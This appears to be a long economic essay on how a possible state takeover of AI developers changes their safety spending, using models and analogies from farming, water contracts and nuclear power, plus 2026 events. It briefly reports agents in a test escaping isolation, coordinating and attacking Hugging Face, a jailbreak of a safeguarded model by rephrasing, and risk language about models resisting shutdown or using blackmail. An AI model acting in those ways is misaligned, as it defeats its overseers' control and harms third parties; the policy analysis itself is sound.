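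This reasoning changes if the owners care about more than money, as Anthropic's founders say they do. Such owners would pay for some safety work that brings them no profit, and whether they would cut it if they expected a takeover depends on what they think the state would do with it. A published method for detecting deceptive models stays useful whoever owns the company, so a founder who funds that research for the public's sake has the same reason to do so whatever the chance of a takeover. A policy of refusing to sell a model for mass surveillance is more fragile, because a new controller could cancel it in a day.

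In the square-root example, suppose the owners also value the public benefit of safety work at √s, in the same units as their profits. With no takeover risk, they would spend $2.25 billion on safety. With a 30 percent risk, they would spend $1.44 billion if they expected the public benefit to survive the takeover, a cut of 36 percent. If they expected state managers to discard the work, they would spend $1.10 billion, a cut of 51 percent. These owners spend more than profit-seekers in every case, but they cut spending by the same percentage if they expect the state to discard the work.

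### Competition from capability spending

Developers also spend money on making their models more capable, and a state that takes over a developer is more likely to pay for that than for safety spending. American courts usually measure just compensation by market value, which for an AI developer depends heavily on revenue and on how good its models are. An appraiser can count the customers and run the models on standard tests. Officials who take over a developer to stay ahead of a rival state presumably want the capabilities too, which gives them some reason to pay the people who built them.

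Suppose that compensation covers the full value of capability work and none of the value of safety work. The owners have no reason to cut capability spending, since they will get its value back whether or not the takeover happens. But they multiply the value of safety work by 1 − p.

Capability research and safety research also compete for computing power. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of it, and both kinds of research add to the company's value according to the same square-root formula. With no takeover risk, the owners split the computing power equally. With a 30 percent risk, and compensation for capability alone, they give safety only about a third. This shift depends on the state paying for capability but not safety. If it would pay for neither, the risk would reduce the return on both by the same proportion, and the split would stay equal.

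A state might not do this. Some of the most valuable capability work, such as unpublished training methods and half-finished models, is also hard to appraise. A government that took control cheaply through a few special voting shares, as Porcaro imagines, might pay for neither capability work nor safety work. Some safety work would also be easy for officials to value. A government worried about espionage, for example, would surely value good protection for the model weights.

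### Farmers who might lose their land

The United States has not yet fully nationalized any AI developer, so the best tests of the cut effect come from elsewhere. Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), in *Hazards of Expropriation*, studied farmers in northeast China. Villages there owned most farmland collectively, and village leaders occasionally moved plots between households, partly to keep landholdings in line with family size and partly to reward or punish households over grain quotas and taxes. A farmer might improve a plot and then lose it to a neighbour, who would get the benefit.

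The study compares organic and chemical fertilizer. Organic fertilizer, a mixture of manure, dredged soil and rotted plants, improves the soil for four or five years. Using it is hard work, taking up about 8 percent of the days a family spent growing crops. Chemical fertilizer works for a single season. A farmer who fears losing a plot next year should therefore use less organic fertilizer on it, but has no such reason to use less chemical fertilizer.

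In the researchers' model, the farmer adds organic matter to the soil until the extra yield it brings each year equals

c(r + δ + h)

where c is the cost of the fertilizer, r is the farmer's discount rate, δ is the rate at which the organic matter wears out, and h is the yearly risk of losing the plot. The risk of losing the land works like a higher interest rate. Using the middle values that Jacoby and his colleagues considered for r and δ (0.1 and 0.58), and the median risk they estimated (0.106), the return the farmer requires rises from 68 to 79 percent of cost, or by about a sixth. If the organic matter wore out at only 5 percent a year, the same risk would raise the required return from 15 to 26 percent, or by about 70 percent. An AI developer's long-term research programme is more like the second case than the first, so one would expect a risk of this kind to affect it more than it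 affects manure.

The data came from a 1995 survey of 727 households in 31 villages. Jacoby and his colleagues used how long households had held 2,898 collective plots to estimate the risk of losing each one. The typical plot had roughly an 11 percent chance of changing hands within a year. They then compared this risk with fertilizer use on 961 plots for which the survey had more detail. Farmers on about two thirds of those plots didn't know when their right to the land would expire.

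Where the risk was 10 percent higher (11 percent instead of 10, for example), farmers used nearly 4 percent less organic fertilizer. The researchers found no clear effect on the use of nitrogen or phosphate, the two chemical fertilizers. In addition, 108 households farmed both a collective plot and a private plot, which leaders rarely took away. These households put about a third more organic fertilizer on their private plot than on their collective one, but about the same amount of chemical fertilizer on both.

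The main weakness is that nearly all the differences in risk were between villages, and the study covered only 31. Villages whose leaders often reassigned land might have had worse soil, or richer farmers with better uses for their time. The result barely changed when the researchers controlled for wealth, farm equipment, livestock, family labour and each village's general productivity. The comparison with chemical fertilizer is also reassuring, because less diligent farmers would probably have used less of that too.

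However, the farmers didn't neglect all work that might have had lasting benefits. Jacoby and colleagues found no effect on the time families spent levelling fields and clearing ditches, or on how often they rotated crops. They suggest that most of this maintenance has to be repeated each year, so it isn't an investment. That would fit the theory, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

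They also found that the neglect did little damage. A guarantee that farmers could keep their land for 15 or 30 years would have raised the value of the median plot by less than 1 percent, because organic fertilizer contributed only modestly to the harvest. Leight (2013), in *Reallocating wealth?*, also found that insecure farmers invest less, but estimated much greater harm. Using villages' past land shifts to separate the effect of insecurity from other differences, she found that a higher probability of losing the current plot reduced farm inputs and output by around one standard deviation, which is a very large effect.

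For AI, too, even if we knew that a 10 percent chance of nationalization reduced safety spending by 10 or 20 percent, we would still need to know what the missing work would have prevented. Farmers can tell from maize yields within a few years what manure was worth, but the value of research that reduces the chance of a rare disaster may never become apparent.

In one important way, the Chinese farmers had more reason to invest than an AI developer's owners do, because a farmer who kept the plot collected the whole benefit of the manure, whereas much of the benefit of AI safety work goes to strangers. The farmers also knew their risk much better, having watched leaders move plots for over a decade, while an AI executive's estimate of p is a guess about an event without a close precedent. The researchers estimated the risk mainly from village policy, which a single farmer could hardly change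 by spreading more manure. The study is therefore a good test of the cut effect alone, but a poor guide to cases where a government might respond to a developer's safety record.

### Water pipes at the end of a contract

French water companies are a closer match for safety work that outsiders can't see. A French town owns its water pipes but often hires a private company to run the service for a fixed number of years, and some contracts make the company responsible for replacing pipes. A pipe lasts about 50 years, much longer than any of these contracts. The pipes are also underground, so the town can't easily check which ones the company has replaced or how worn the rest are.

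If the company loses the contract when it expires, it can ask for compensation for pipes it hasn't yet paid off. But the town already owns the pipes and has the final say on the price. The company also knows more about the pipes than the town does, so the town has reason to suspect that the claim is inflated. In 2003 France's national audit office complained that water companies' accounts were often too opaque for towns to trace spending on renewal. In the model, C′(s) is small because neither side can prove what the work was worth.

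Chong and Huet (2009), in *Partenariats public-privé et investissements de fin de contrat*, looked for signs that companies invest less as the end of their contract approaches. From a 2001 sample of 5,000 towns, they kept 2,291 that had the kinds of contract under which a company might pay for long-lived equipment. They had no figures for how much companies and towns invested, so they used the fixed part of the household water bill, which the company and the town share. The town uses its share to finance its own investments, and on average it received 21 percent.

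The town's share of investment was higher in contracts closer to expiry. In contracts up to eight years old, it was 0.2 percentage points higher for each year nearer the end. In older contracts, which tended to leave more of the investment to the company, it was about 0.65 points higher per year. Chong and Huet conclude that towns take over investment because the companies hold back.

That is a sensible reading of the data, but the measure is indirect because the researchers could see only who collected the money, not who replaced which pipes. They also compared different towns in a single year instead of following the same contracts over time. Shortly before that year, two laws had changed how towns awarded contracts and how long contracts could last. Old contracts could differ from new ones in ways the statistical controls missed.

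The companies seem to hold back even though they rarely lose a contract. According to Chong and Huet, only about one in ten contracts passes to a new operator when it ends, but they point out that the amount at stake matters as well as the probability. A company that replaces a pipe a year before its contract ends has almost no time to recover the cost, so it can sensibly wait until it knows whether it has won the renewal. An AI developer's owners could likewise have good reason to postpone an expensive long-term safety project if they expected a decision on nationalization soon, even if they thought the government would probably decide against it.

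The French towns could deal with the neglect by paying for the pipes themselves. A government would find it much harder to do the same with an AI developer it didn't yet control. It could fund outside researchers, but they would lack access to the company's unreleased models and much of its computing power.

A government can also try to specify in the contract what condition the asset must be in at handover. In its guidance, the World Bank warns that contractors have little reason to maintain infrastructure near the end of a contract, and says that well-designed contracts need specific clauses on handing it back. Such clauses suit assets like roads and pumps, which an inspector can test against a standard. No comparable standard exists for the condition of an AI developer's alignment research.

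### Coal owners and train operators

British coal mining is the obvious place to look for neglect before an actual nationalization. The Labour Party won the July 1945 election after promising to take over the mines, and Parliament passed the *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act* (1946) on 12 July of the following year. The National Coal Board took control on 1 January 1947. The owners could therefore be nearly certain for almost 18 months that they would lose their mines.

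Poor upkeep in those months would not by itself show a cut effect, though. The industry had just come through a war in which the government controlled much of what it did, and critics had complained about its outdated methods long before the election. A fair test would compare work that pays off slowly, such as sinking a new shaft, with work that pays off within months, as Jacoby and his colleagues did with fertilizer. If the owners cut the slow work much more sharply after the election, that would be good evidence of a response to nationalization rather than to general hardship. Even then, the evidence would apply more to takeovers that are sure to happen than to the uncertain kind that AI developers face.

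Evidence from Britain's railways goes against the theory. After privatizing the railways in the 1990s, the government awarded most passenger routes to private operators for about seven years, while a train lasts 30 years or more. Affuso and Newbery (2000), in *Investment, Re-procurement and Franchise Contract Length in the British Railway Industry*, found that operators with shorter contracts invested more beyond what their contracts required, although one would expect them to invest less in new trains.

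The researchers think operators may have done this to show the regulator their commitment to the route and improve their chance of keeping it. Investing late may also have discouraged rivals by making it more expensive to compete. The strategy was not very risky for the operators, because three leasing companies generally owned the trains and bore most of the risk that a train would be worth little when the contract ended.

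Chong and Huet argue that this makes the railways a poor test of the theory, which concerns people who invest their own money. Discussing a later version of the study, they add that the extra investment was less likely where assets were tied to a particular use, so operators may have paid mostly for things that would keep their value elsewhere. Both points make the rail result easier to reconcile with the French one, but they don't show that British operators would have neglected assets they owned.

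An AI developer bears most of the cost of its safety work and can't return an unfinished research programme to a leasing company, so in that respect it is closer to the French water companies. But officials can see some of its safety work, such as an outside audit or an announced delay, as easily as they can see a new train. Owners who expect officials to notice this work may behave more like the British train operators.

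## How an expected takeover can raise safety spending

The model so far holds the chance of a takeover, p, fixed. But owners may be able to lower it by spending more on safety, much as the British train operators may have hoped to keep their routes by investing more. Each dollar spent on safety would then also slightly raise the owners' chance of keeping their company.

### What a smaller risk is worth

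Suppose a developer is worth $1.4 trillion and the state would pay only $1 trillion for it, so a takeover would cost the owners $400 billion. A safety project that lowered the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point would save them, on average, half a percent of $400 billion, or $2 billion. They should pay for the project if it costs less than that, even if it attracts no customers.

In symbols, the chance of a takeover is now p(s), which falls as safety spending s rises. The owners still maximize (1 − p)V(s) + pC(s) − s, but the condition at which they stop spending has an extra term:

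(1 − p)V′(s) + pC′(s) − p′(s)(V − C) = 1

V − C is the loss from a takeover, and p′(s) is the change in takeover risk when the owners spend one more dollar. If spending lowers the risk, p′(s) is negative, so the minus sign makes the extra term positive. That term, the fall in risk times the loss, is the preemption effect.

Suppose safety work brings the owners no other return, so neither V nor C depends on it. For illustration, let p = p₀ − 0.005√s, with s in billions of dollars. The first billion lowers the risk by half a percentage point. The extra term is 400 × 0.0025/√s, or 1/√s, so the owners stop at s = 1. They spend $1 billion and gain $2 billion on average. Spending $4 billion would double the reduction in risk, but the extra $3 billion would bring them only another $2 billion.

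With a fixed risk, owners who cared only about profit would have spent nothing on this work.

The starting risk p₀ does not affect how much the owners spend. If a billion dollars lowered the risk by half a percentage point in both cases, a company with a 5 percent chance of takeover would spend as much on preventing it as a company with a 50 percent chance. Spending does depend on the size of the loss, and in this example it rises with the square of that loss. To avoid a compulsory order that would cost them $40 billion, the owners would spend only $10 million. Officials may be easier to influence over an order than over nationalization, though. If safety work lowered the risk of an order ten times as much as it lowers the risk of nationalization, the owners would again spend $1 billion.

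Some losses from a takeover don't appear in the share price. Anthropic's founders would lose their final say over the company, and senior managers at any developer could lose their jobs. Because these people set the safety budget, they might spend money on safety to prevent a takeover that would leave ordinary shareholders no poorer.

Where safety work also has commercial value, the cut effect and the preemption effect push the same budget in opposite directions. In the earlier square-root example, the owners spent $1 billion on safety with no takeover risk and $0.49 billion with a fixed risk of 30 percent. If the risk starts at 30 percent but falls with spending as above, and a takeover would cost them about $400 billion, they spend about $2.9 billion. The two effects cancel when the loss from a takeover is $120 billion at a 30 percent risk, or only $20 billion at a 5 percent risk.

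Those figures depend on the invented 0.005, so nobody has reason to believe the preemption effect is as strong as they suggest. If a billion dollars of safety work lowered the takeover risk by only 0.05 percentage points, the loss would have to reach $1.2 trillion before the effects cancelled at a 30 percent risk. Nobody has measured how safety work changes this risk for an AI developer, and some safety conduct, such as refusing military work, might raise it.

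### Why officials might hold back

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) works out the reasoning behind p(s) for polluters. To get a law passed, people have to organize, inform themselves and lobby. Companies can exploit this by cleaning up just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

Suppose the residents near some factories would gain $50 million from a strict pollution law, and a campaign for it would cost them $30 million. They would campaign, for a net gain of $20 million. If the factories first cleaned up enough to give the residents half of the $50 million, the law would add only $25 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so the residents would not campaign. They would end up $25 million better off instead of $20 million, and the factories would avoid the stricter law. The air would still be dirtier than under the law.

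Maxwell and colleagues compare this with a business that tries to keep a competitor out of its market, usually by investing in ways that would make entry unprofitable. The polluters instead make their opponents better off, so that the opponents have less to gain by fighting.

A takeover also has drawbacks for the government, including lawsuits and the possible departure of the engineers. Owners who followed this reasoning would aim to keep the danger low enough that a takeover wasn't worth those drawbacks, and would have no reason to go further. Where a takeover would be legally and practically difficult, a little safety work might be enough to deter one. The argument is weaker in an emergency, when officials may give these drawbacks little weight.

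Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to gauge the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases when membership rose. That fits the theory, but companies may also cut pollution voluntarily to avoid boycotts, liability or frequent inspections (Innes and Sam, 2008). Conservation groups can organize boycotts as well as lobby for laws, so the test doesn't establish that fear of government caused the whole response.

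A company can also bargain with the government directly. Segerson and Miceli modelled agreements that polluters accept because they face a threat of legislation, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). If a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing, the company should accept any agreement that costs it less than $40 million. How much protection the public gets depends on how serious the threat is and which side bargains better. By this reasoning, a small chance of nationalization would lead to only a modest agreement.

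The US government's 30-day window for examining new AI models resembles such an agreement, although the government has promised nothing in return. Even if it promised not to nationalize a cooperative developer, a later president could break that promise. Owners who expected this would see little benefit in giving anything up for it.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may offer voluntary programmes because political opposition has made a tax impossible. Such programmes give companies some help and good publicity, but they are weak policy instruments. A developer's signature on a voluntary agreement is therefore poor evidence that it feared a harsher alternative.

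### Five companies and one trigger

The reasoning so far applies to a company that pays for safety work and keeps the whole benefit of the lower takeover risk. But a state may respond to an event such as a serious incident at one developer by acting on the entire industry. If the government would take over either every leading developer or none, one company's safety spending also protects its rivals.

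Suppose five companies would each lose $400 billion, and let s in the risk formula be their combined spending. Each company considers only its own loss. Spending stops at a combined $1 billion, because another dollar would then benefit any one company by less than a dollar. One company might pay the whole $1 billion for a $2 billion benefit, while the other four each get the same benefit for free.

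If the five decided together, they would count a combined loss of $2 trillion. The extra term would become 5/√s, and they would spend $25 billion.

| | Total spending | Fall in each company's risk | Average gain per company, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trigger, acting alone | $1 billion | 0.5 points | $1.8 billion |
| Shared trigger, acting together | $25 billion | 2.5 points | $5 billion |
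| Separate trigger for each company | $5 billion | 0.5 points | $1 billion |

Acting together leaves every company better off, but the agreement is hard to maintain. Suppose each company has promised $5 billion and one quietly spends nothing. It saves $5 billion, while the risk rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, which costs it roughly $1.1 billion. All five companies have the same incentive to break the agreement, and if outsiders can't judge how much good safety work a company has done, the others may not notice.

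Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that free-riding does less damage when the government announces a clear target. In their example, two identical firms each earn $100 and emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms $4 a unit if they don't reach that target themselves. Under the tax, each would emit 8 units and earn $64. If they shared the reduction voluntarily, each would earn $96.

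If one firm makes the whole reduction, it has to cut its emissions to 6 units and earns $84, while the other firm earns $100. The firm that cuts still earns more than it would under the tax, so it is willing to do this. Each firm would prefer to be the one that doesn't cut, and the theory doesn't determine which of them will be. In the general version of the model, with any number of identical firms, usually only some cut emissions, and they cut enough to meet the target for all of them.

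The result depends on the sharp threshold at 16 units, because the firm that does the work knows that the tax will come if it stops. A stricter target weakens its incentive to continue. When Dawson and Segerson lower the target to 12 units, the firm that does everything earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, and it also becomes stable for neither firm to act.

AI developers face no such line. No government has announced the level of danger at which it would step in, so no company can know that its own contribution would make the difference. The smooth formula for p, in which every extra dollar helps a little, fits this case better. Dawson and Segerson contrast their result with that of Maxwell and colleagues, whose model has all the firms investing too little.

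The problem disappears when a takeover trigger concerns only one company. When the Department of War suggested that it might invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, other developers faced no such order, and Anthropic would have kept the whole benefit of averting one. In the example, each of the five companies would then spend $1 billion for its own benefit. If the government meant to take over only the company that looked most dangerous, they might spend even more, since each could lower its risk by looking safer than a rival. Part of that money would only shift the risk to another company, but the public would still benefit from any real safety improvements.

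### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

After the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979, American nuclear operators mainly feared that politicians and regulators would stop them from running their plants or finishing new ones. An accident at one company's plant could lead to action against all of them. A government that withdraws a licence on safety grounds doesn't normally buy the plant, so for the owners closure could be worse than nationalization with compensation.

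The threat was serious. A presidential commission reported on the accident that autumn, and Senator Gary Hart told a joint hearing of the U.S. Congress that the report was the most candid and independent assessment of nuclear power so far. The industry was already weak. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, construction of new reactors had almost stopped before the accident, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and a new plant took about twelve years to start up.

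Any nuclear operator's mistake could hurt all the others. In 1983, Graham Allison and Albert Carnesale asked how an accident at any of the world's 200 or so nuclear plants would affect public opinion, and with it the prospects of a plant that a utility was thinking of building (quoted in the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power*, 1992). Even a utility that ran its own reactors perfectly could lose its investment.

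Within months, the utilities had set up a centre to analyse the accident and a committee to plan the industry's follow-up, according to an account from the time published by the National Academies. The industry had realized early that its ways of selecting, training and evaluating plant operators might be inadequate. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that sets standards for running plants and inspects its members. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

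Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He found appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards, and he credits INPO with much of the change. His publisher calls it a "surprising success" for self-regulation. INPO's leaders gave a similar account to the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, but they had an interest in presenting INPO favorably.

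The oil-spill commission attributed INPO to the industry's self-interest. It argued that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The commission added that nuclear operators can't work without the government's permission, and that only 26 utilities owned all the sites. With so few owners, each could watch the others closely.

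The utilities also had a way to punish free-riders. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, stresses the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. He argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realize they were in effect insuring each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, the owners had a reason to police each other whatever the government did, and fear of the government explains less of INPO's success than the commission suggests.

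INPO did not prevent tighter government regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and stricter enforcement after the accident, until a Republican Congress turned against them in the 1990s. Because regulation tightened, it is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the operators' own efforts. In 2009 an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that both the industry and the government had raised their standards dramatically. Still, the owners kept what they had most to lose, their plants and the right to run them.

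Cooperation was cheaper for the utilities than it would be for AI developers. Regulated electricity prices still generally covered the utilities' costs in 1979, so customers paid for much of the extra safety. Most utilities sold power in their own territories, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, so a company that slowed down for the industry's sake could lose business to one that didn't.

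New companies can strain even a successful arrangement. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, although every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

### Trees that help farmers keep their land

Farmers who fear losing their land can act alone and keep the benefit. They may use less manure, as Jacoby and his colleagues found in China, but they can also make their claim harder to dispute, for example by planting a row of trees so that everyone in the village can see who has been working the plot.

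Besley (1995), in *Property Rights and Investment Incentives*, examined whether farmers in two regions of Ghana were improving land to obtain better rights to it. If farmers plant trees to strengthen their rights, the trees may be the reason their plots are secure. Economists who find more trees on secure plots usually conclude instead that security encouraged the planting.

*Land tenure and the management of land and trees* describes a customary system in Ghana's cocoa areas in which farmers receive stronger land rights after planting cocoa. Cocoa revenue did not differ significantly between plots under different kinds of tenure, and the study presents this as support for the view that the promise of secure rights gives farmers similar incentives across them. The promise works because farmers know in advance what they have to do and what they will get for it.

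Ethiopia is a harder test, because the state owns all the land there and local officials have repeatedly redistributed it. *Tenure Security and Land-Related Investment*, by Deininger, Jin and colleagues, uses a 2001 survey of 8,540 farm households. About 9 percent of farmers had gained or lost land through redistribution between 1991 and 1998, and only 27 percent felt sure it wouldn't happen again. One household could hardly prevent a redistribution in its village, but it could try to keep its own plot from being included.

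The researchers model a farmer whose investment may raise the harvest, the chance of keeping the land, or both. A farmer who fears losing the land invests less if investment only raises the harvest, and more if it only protects the claim. If it does both, the fear could raise or lower investment, as it could for the AI developer whose owners face both the cut effect and the preemption effect.

To tell these motives apart, Deininger and colleagues compared trees with terraces, the banks that farmers build across slopes to hold soil and water. Trees are conspicuous, but most in this setting were eucalyptus, and planting them had no measurable effect on farm income. Terraces are less noticeable but raised net income by roughly a third.

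In a typical district, where redistribution had affected about 8 percent of households, farmers were 2 percentage points more likely to plant trees and 2 points less likely to build terraces than farmers in a district with no redistribution. Households that had themselves gained or lost land were a further 7 points less likely to build terraces, but no more or less likely to plant trees.

This pattern is what one would expect if farmers planted trees to protect their claims. *Tenure security and land-related investment* (Deininger and Jin, 2006), the published version of the study, finds "some support" for that motive in trees and none in terraces. The effect on trees is small, and the negative result for terraces appears only after the researchers control for other differences, especially farmers' access to government advice. In the unadjusted figures for Amhara, where a fifth of households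 had been through a redistribution, 88 percent had recently built or maintained terraces, against 31 percent in the southern region, where redistribution was rare.

The results are different for farmers' expectations. Farmers who thought a future land redistribution was possible were about 5 percentage points less likely to plant trees and 4 points less likely to build terraces. Those who expected one within five years were another 18 points less likely to build terraces. These results are more relevant to AI owners, who act on something closer to expectations than to past experience.

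The two results for trees do not necessarily conflict. The survey measured expectations in 2001, after the farmers had planted their trees, and some may have felt safer because of them. Deininger and colleagues think this unlikely, since the question was about redistribution in the whole village, which one farmer's trees could hardly affect.

Even where planting does secure a plot, they consider it inefficient, because a clear government statement of farmers' rights would provide the same security with fewer resources and leave farmers free to work on terraces.

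## Which safety conduct makes a takeover less likely, and which makes it more likely

Safety spending can protect owners from a takeover only if it weakens whatever would cause one. In the formula p(s), the risk of a takeover falls as spending rises, whatever the government's motive. In 2026, however, the US government threatened or used its powers against AI developers several times, for largely unrelated reasons.

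Officials and commentators have mostly discussed four triggers for a takeover. A serious accident might persuade the government that private companies can't control their models. A new ability might seem too dangerous or too useful to leave in private hands. A developer might refuse to let the state use its models as it wishes. Finally, voters might demand a share of the wealth that AI creates, or the government might rescue a developer that had run out of money.

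| Trigger | Does safety spending affect it? | Effect on the risk of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | Yes, but a rival's accident can have the same result | Lowers it |
| Dangerous new ability | Partly: safeguards limit misuse, but tests also show officials what the model can do | Could lower or raise it |
| Refusal to serve the state's purposes | Barely, because the refusal is a sales policy | Little from spending; the refusal itself raises it |
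| Claims on AI wealth, or rescue of a failing company | Barely | Close to none |

### Accidents

The argument that safety spending lowers takeover risk is strongest for accidents. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could make safety incidents and "regulatory intervention" more likely.

A developer can prevent only its own accidents. Suppose each of five companies has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, and the government would take over all five after any one accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6 percent. A company that halves its own accident risk lowers that figure only to about 8.7 percent, so about nine tenths of its takeover risk remains.

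In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

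Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several leading developers. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists the commission's inquiry among the company's open disputes with Washington. Axios reported that the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach doesn't explain why the commission's investigation began.

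On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

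Less than three months after a developer's agents had attacked another company, the government accepted a voluntary accord. An accident of this size seems to bring inquiries and voluntary commitments, at least under this administration. This response is a poor guide to how officials would react to an accident that killed people. The accord might even make that reaction harsher, because the government would find it hard to excuse a company that had promised to listen to auditors and then ignored them.

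### The June export controls

In June 2026 the government acted over the dangerous hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model, which came in two versions. Mythos 5 had the full abilities, and Fable 5, the version for wider sale, had safeguards to keep customers from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, got Fable 5 to give out information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, though some reports suggest that the company went to Anthropic first.

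On Friday 12 June, Anthropic took both models offline because of the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. Anthropic still tells investors that the controls could return.

The simplest reading supports the preemption effect. A safeguard failed, the government took control of who could use the models, and a better safeguard might have prevented this. Owners who lose their two newest products for more than two weeks have a strong reason to spend more on testing safeguards before release.

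Security specialists disputed how serious the weakness was. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter organized by Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, that called the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, the Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, told Roytburg that no useful model is ever fully protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards). If he is right, even a very large safety budget leaves some weakness that could justify an order.

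Wysopal also complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government decided. Dawson and Segerson's polluters knew exactly how much they had to clean up to avoid the tax, but Anthropic had no such target, so it couldn't know whether spending another million dollars on Fable 5's safeguards would have kept the model on sale.

The company's manner may have mattered as much as its safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic had brushed off the White House's concerns that users could get around the safeguards. If the company had conceded the point and offered a fix, it might have avoided the order at little cost. Hostility from an earlier dispute may also have contributed. Two days after Anthropic withdrew the models, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated on social media that his department had thrown the company out three months earlier. The Commerce Department issued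 the order, not the War Department, but outsiders can't tell whether an equally flawed model from a friendlier company would have escaped it.

### Do warnings invite control?

Some safety work tests how dangerous a model is, and the results can frighten officials. If a developer publishes a test in which its model helps a novice break into a power company, officials who could not have run the test themselves learn that a private company owns something dangerous. They may decide that it shouldn't. A rival that never ran the test has no alarming result to publish, so its model looks safer.

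If this argument is right, owners who fear a takeover have a reason to test less and disclose less of what they find. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that anyone who spends trillions building something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. He thought the June order would have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

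Anthropic's public statements could frighten officials. Its prospectus lists the possibility that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to preserve their access, according to CBS News. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a governance issue with consequences for society. According to Boston 25 News, Amodei gave a stronger warning in September, saying that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents to seize the whole internet might be six months to a year away.

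The warning doesn't seem to have made the administration want control of Anthropic. In the same month Trump attacked Amodei on social media, calling him a "perfect little angel", and then signed the voluntary accord. Officials who think a company is exaggerating have no reason to take it over for safety's sake. A later administration might believe the same warnings, which the company could no longer take back.

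The usual argument against hiding a dangerous test result is that an accident will expose the danger anyway, and the government will then respond more harshly. This argument's strength depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose publishing the result would raise the chance of a takeover by 2 percentage points, but hiding it and having an accident expose it would raise the chance by 20 points, because officials would also learn that the company knew. Secrecy then lowers the takeover risk only if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent.

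For a model on general sale, exposure is probably more likely than that. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 by rephrasing a question, and Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic but also sells competing models, had its own reasons to report it. A company can more easily keep quiet about a model it uses only internally. A manager who expects to leave soon may also care little about an accident five years away, which weakens the reply for the people who decide what to publish.

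A developer can also tell officials about a problem privately and show them the fix at the same time. The government's voluntary 30-day window for examining new models lets developers do this before release. Anthropic has gone further by agreeing to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept these evaluators even if its rivals didn't. If the evaluators can report what they see, the company gains almost nothing by hiding a bad result, so it has less reason to avoid looking for one.

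### The Pentagon dispute

The longest conflict of 2026 was over Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US military had been using the models under licence, including in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). When the two sides negotiated a long-term agreement, the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding those two uses.

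Hegseth and Amodei met in the last week of February but did not settle the matter (Kahn, 2026, *In its fight with the Pentagon*). The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to comply. If it refused, the Pentagon might bar it from doing business with any company that also worked for the military. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to hand over an unrestricted version of Claude. Fortune (2026) noted that this would mean using emergency powers to settle a contract dispute in peacetime, and that forcing a company to produce something is closer to nationalization than forcing it to share information.

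One threat treated Claude as essential to national security, and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. When the deadline passed, the government chose to exclude the company. Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let his department keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work.

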